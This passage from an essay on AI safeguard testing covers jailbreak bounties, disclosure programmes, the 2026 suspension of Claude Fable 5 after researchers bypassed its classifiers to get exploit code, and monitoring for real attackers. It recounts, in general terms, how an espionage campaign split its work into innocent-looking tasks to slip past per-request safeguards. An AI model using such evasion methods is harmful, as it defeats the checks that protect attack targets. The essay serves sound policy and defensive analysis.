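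| OpenAI, July 2026 | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biological challenge | $50,000 |

The terms affect what an unclaimed reward would prove. OpenAI's 2025 and April 2026 programmes offered the full reward only for a single prompt that worked on every question. A real attacker can use a different prompt for each question, and OpenAI recognised this in 2025 by offering a smaller $10,000 reward for several prompts that together answered all ten questions. Even if nobody won the full $25,000 reward, the system could still have been vulnerable to someone using two or three jailbreaks.

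The reward also limits how long a sensible participant will keep trying. Suppose a researcher values her time at $200 an hour and thinks she has a one in five chance of winning. A $50,000 reward is then worth 50 hours of work, and a $35,000 reward is worth 35. The hardest jailbreak in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of two designs took 100 hours to find, so she would probably give up too early to find one like it. Some people will work longer for the challenge or the reputation, although confidentiality rules make it harder to gain a reputation from the work.

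Participants in Anthropic's programme get free access to the classifiers that guard its most advanced public model, so they test what an attacker would face. Anthropic also uses the programme to check whether its monitoring detects the participants. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's permanent programmes both concentrate on biology, and OpenAI's general safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, so someone who finds a reliable way to make a model write scam scripts has no obvious place to claim a reward.

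### Reporting weaknesses like software bugs

Computer security has an older system for people who find a fault without being hired to look for one. They tell the software company privately, give it a limited time to fix the fault, and can then publish what they found. In September 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's computer security agency, considered how far this system could work for AI safeguards in *From bugs to bypasses*.

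Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the NCSC broadly welcomed public disclosure programmes for safeguard bypasses. The NCSC advised developers to define clearly what counts as a success, deal with known weaknesses before inviting reports, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. It also warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer.

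Two of the open questions concern how jailbreaks differ from ordinary software faults. A fault usually affects one product, but a jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so reporting it to one company doesn't protect the others' users. A jailbreak's severity is also hard to judge without knowing how people will use the model.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that AI companies' disclosure system is much worse than the one in computer security. They report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply. Anthropic and OpenAI accept reports of jailbreaks involving such weapons through their bounties, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements.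 Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. A researcher therefore can't freely warn another company whose model has the same weakness, and the public can't find out how often the safeguards fail unless the company running the bounty publishes this.

The companies also grade the reports themselves, even though a serious finding is bad publicity for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish their grading rules and to let researchers describe a jailbreak in general terms once it has been fixed or a set time has passed. In the longer term, they want an independent body to receive reports, grade them, pass them to every affected company and publish statistics. The US centre CERT/CC has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities in a similar way since 1988.

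Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in more outside testing. The argument about shared jailbreaks is still strong, because no single company's programme can solve that problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report Google's objection that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across many disciplines, and reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if Google is right about how long fixes take, it would learn from an early report that its risk estimate was out of date.

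### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led to a model being withdrawn from use. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to both after learning that researchers at Amazon had got round Fable 5's safeguards. The order, which *Fable’s Return and Fallout* attributes to the Department of Commerce, required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day.

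Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many weaker models identified the same vulnerabilities and that all the models it tested could write the same demonstration code. It trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

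Anthropic describes the jailbreak as minor because its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. An attacker can therefore get past the classifiers without obtaining anything Anthropic was trying to withhold. The distinction is reasonable, but it comes from the company whose product was suspended. Anthropic reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but gives no figures.

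The government and Anthropic had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could get it. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4. If the attacker gains nothing beyond existing tools, the level is 0 whatever the other scores are. Assessors can raise the calculated level but can't lower it.

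On this scale, the same jailbreak can become less serious over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so a jailbreak that let a model find it then would have scored highly. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. That makes sense for one known flaw, but as with any marginal risk argument, total danger could grow while each new jailbreak scores low.

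Anthropic's own judgement soon changed as well. In September, within three months of the suspension, it released Fable 5.1, which users may use to find vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits. Anthropic was now allowing much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a jailbreak to get.

The case shows that a developer can withdraw a model at once and strengthen its safeguards within a month, as Clymer and colleagues' third policy requires. But Anthropic acted on a government order, so it is little evidence that a company would withdraw a profitable model because of its own risk estimate. Anthropic has now promised to start work immediately on the most severe jailbreaks, monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and give the government its new safeguards to test.

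### Watching for real attackers

Bounties and disclosure programmes depend on people who want to help, but account monitoring can also catch attackers. The company can then change the safeguards for an individual user. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. A flagged attacker then faces stricter safeguards than most testers do, at least until he opens another account.

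Monitoring after the fact requires records. Anthropic is building a system that stores business customers' data on infrastructure the customers control. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic retaining their data. They have good reasons to want privacy, but if one of them turned out to be a criminal, or a criminal took over one of their accounts, Anthropic might have little evidence to search.

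The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 shows why such records matter. The attackers used Anthropic's programming agent against about thirty targets and gave it small jobs that looked like legitimate work, so safeguards that checked one request at a time did not detect the campaign. Anthropic uncovered the campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions, which was possible only after the attack had begun.

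The campaign also fits badly with a threat model built around novices. Anthropic attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state, which presumably already had skilled hackers. Such a group needs less explanation than an amateur does, but it can still gain a great deal from an agent that does the work for it. Clymer and colleagues' novice can use only about three answers a day because he has to act on each one himself. An agent acts on its own results, so it can use thousands of requests a day, and patching jailbreaks every 24 hours would protect much less. A developer updating its threat model after this case would have to add skilled groups that use AI for labour and measure how much of an operation they could finish before anyone noticed.

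### What does a short list of incidents mean?

Public records of serious misuse are still limited. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons and planning attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. If accurate, these reports show that dangerous people are trying to misuse the models, but not how much the models helped them. Companies' own reports cover only the misuse they detected and chose to publish.

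A short list of known misuse cases could mean that few people attempt serious misuse, that the safeguards stop those who do, or that nobody notices when they succeed. Other evidence can help distinguish these explanations. If the safeguards are stopping attempts, the developer's logs should contain many blocked ones. If few people try, even a sensitive monitor should find little. If detection is poor, victims, police and other companies will keep finding cases that the developer missed.

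A developer can also measure how much misuse its monitoring misses by having a red team run disguised campaigns on the live service. If the monitoring catches 20 of 50 test campaigns, or 40%, and four real campaigns in the same period, there were probably around ten real campaigns in total. If it had caught only 5% of the test campaigns, the same four cases would suggest about 80. The estimate is rough with so few cases, and too low if real attackers hide better than the red team, but it is far more informative than the number four alone. This method can't cover misuse of open-weight models.

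Detection also affects how strong a developer thinks its safeguards need to be. Google, for example, may consider how often misuse has occurred when it assesses the remaining risk. A company with poor monitoring would record few incidents and could conclude that weaker safeguards were enough.

Even if a developer detected every successful attack, it would learn little about its safeguards against the rarest disasters, because a decade without such an attack is likely whether or not the safeguards work. Blocked and abandoned attempts are more common, so developers can use them to spot a change in the threat much sooner. The developer in the worked example would know from a sudden rise in blocked attempts that its assumption of 10 attempts a year was out of date, perhaps years before anyone succeeded.
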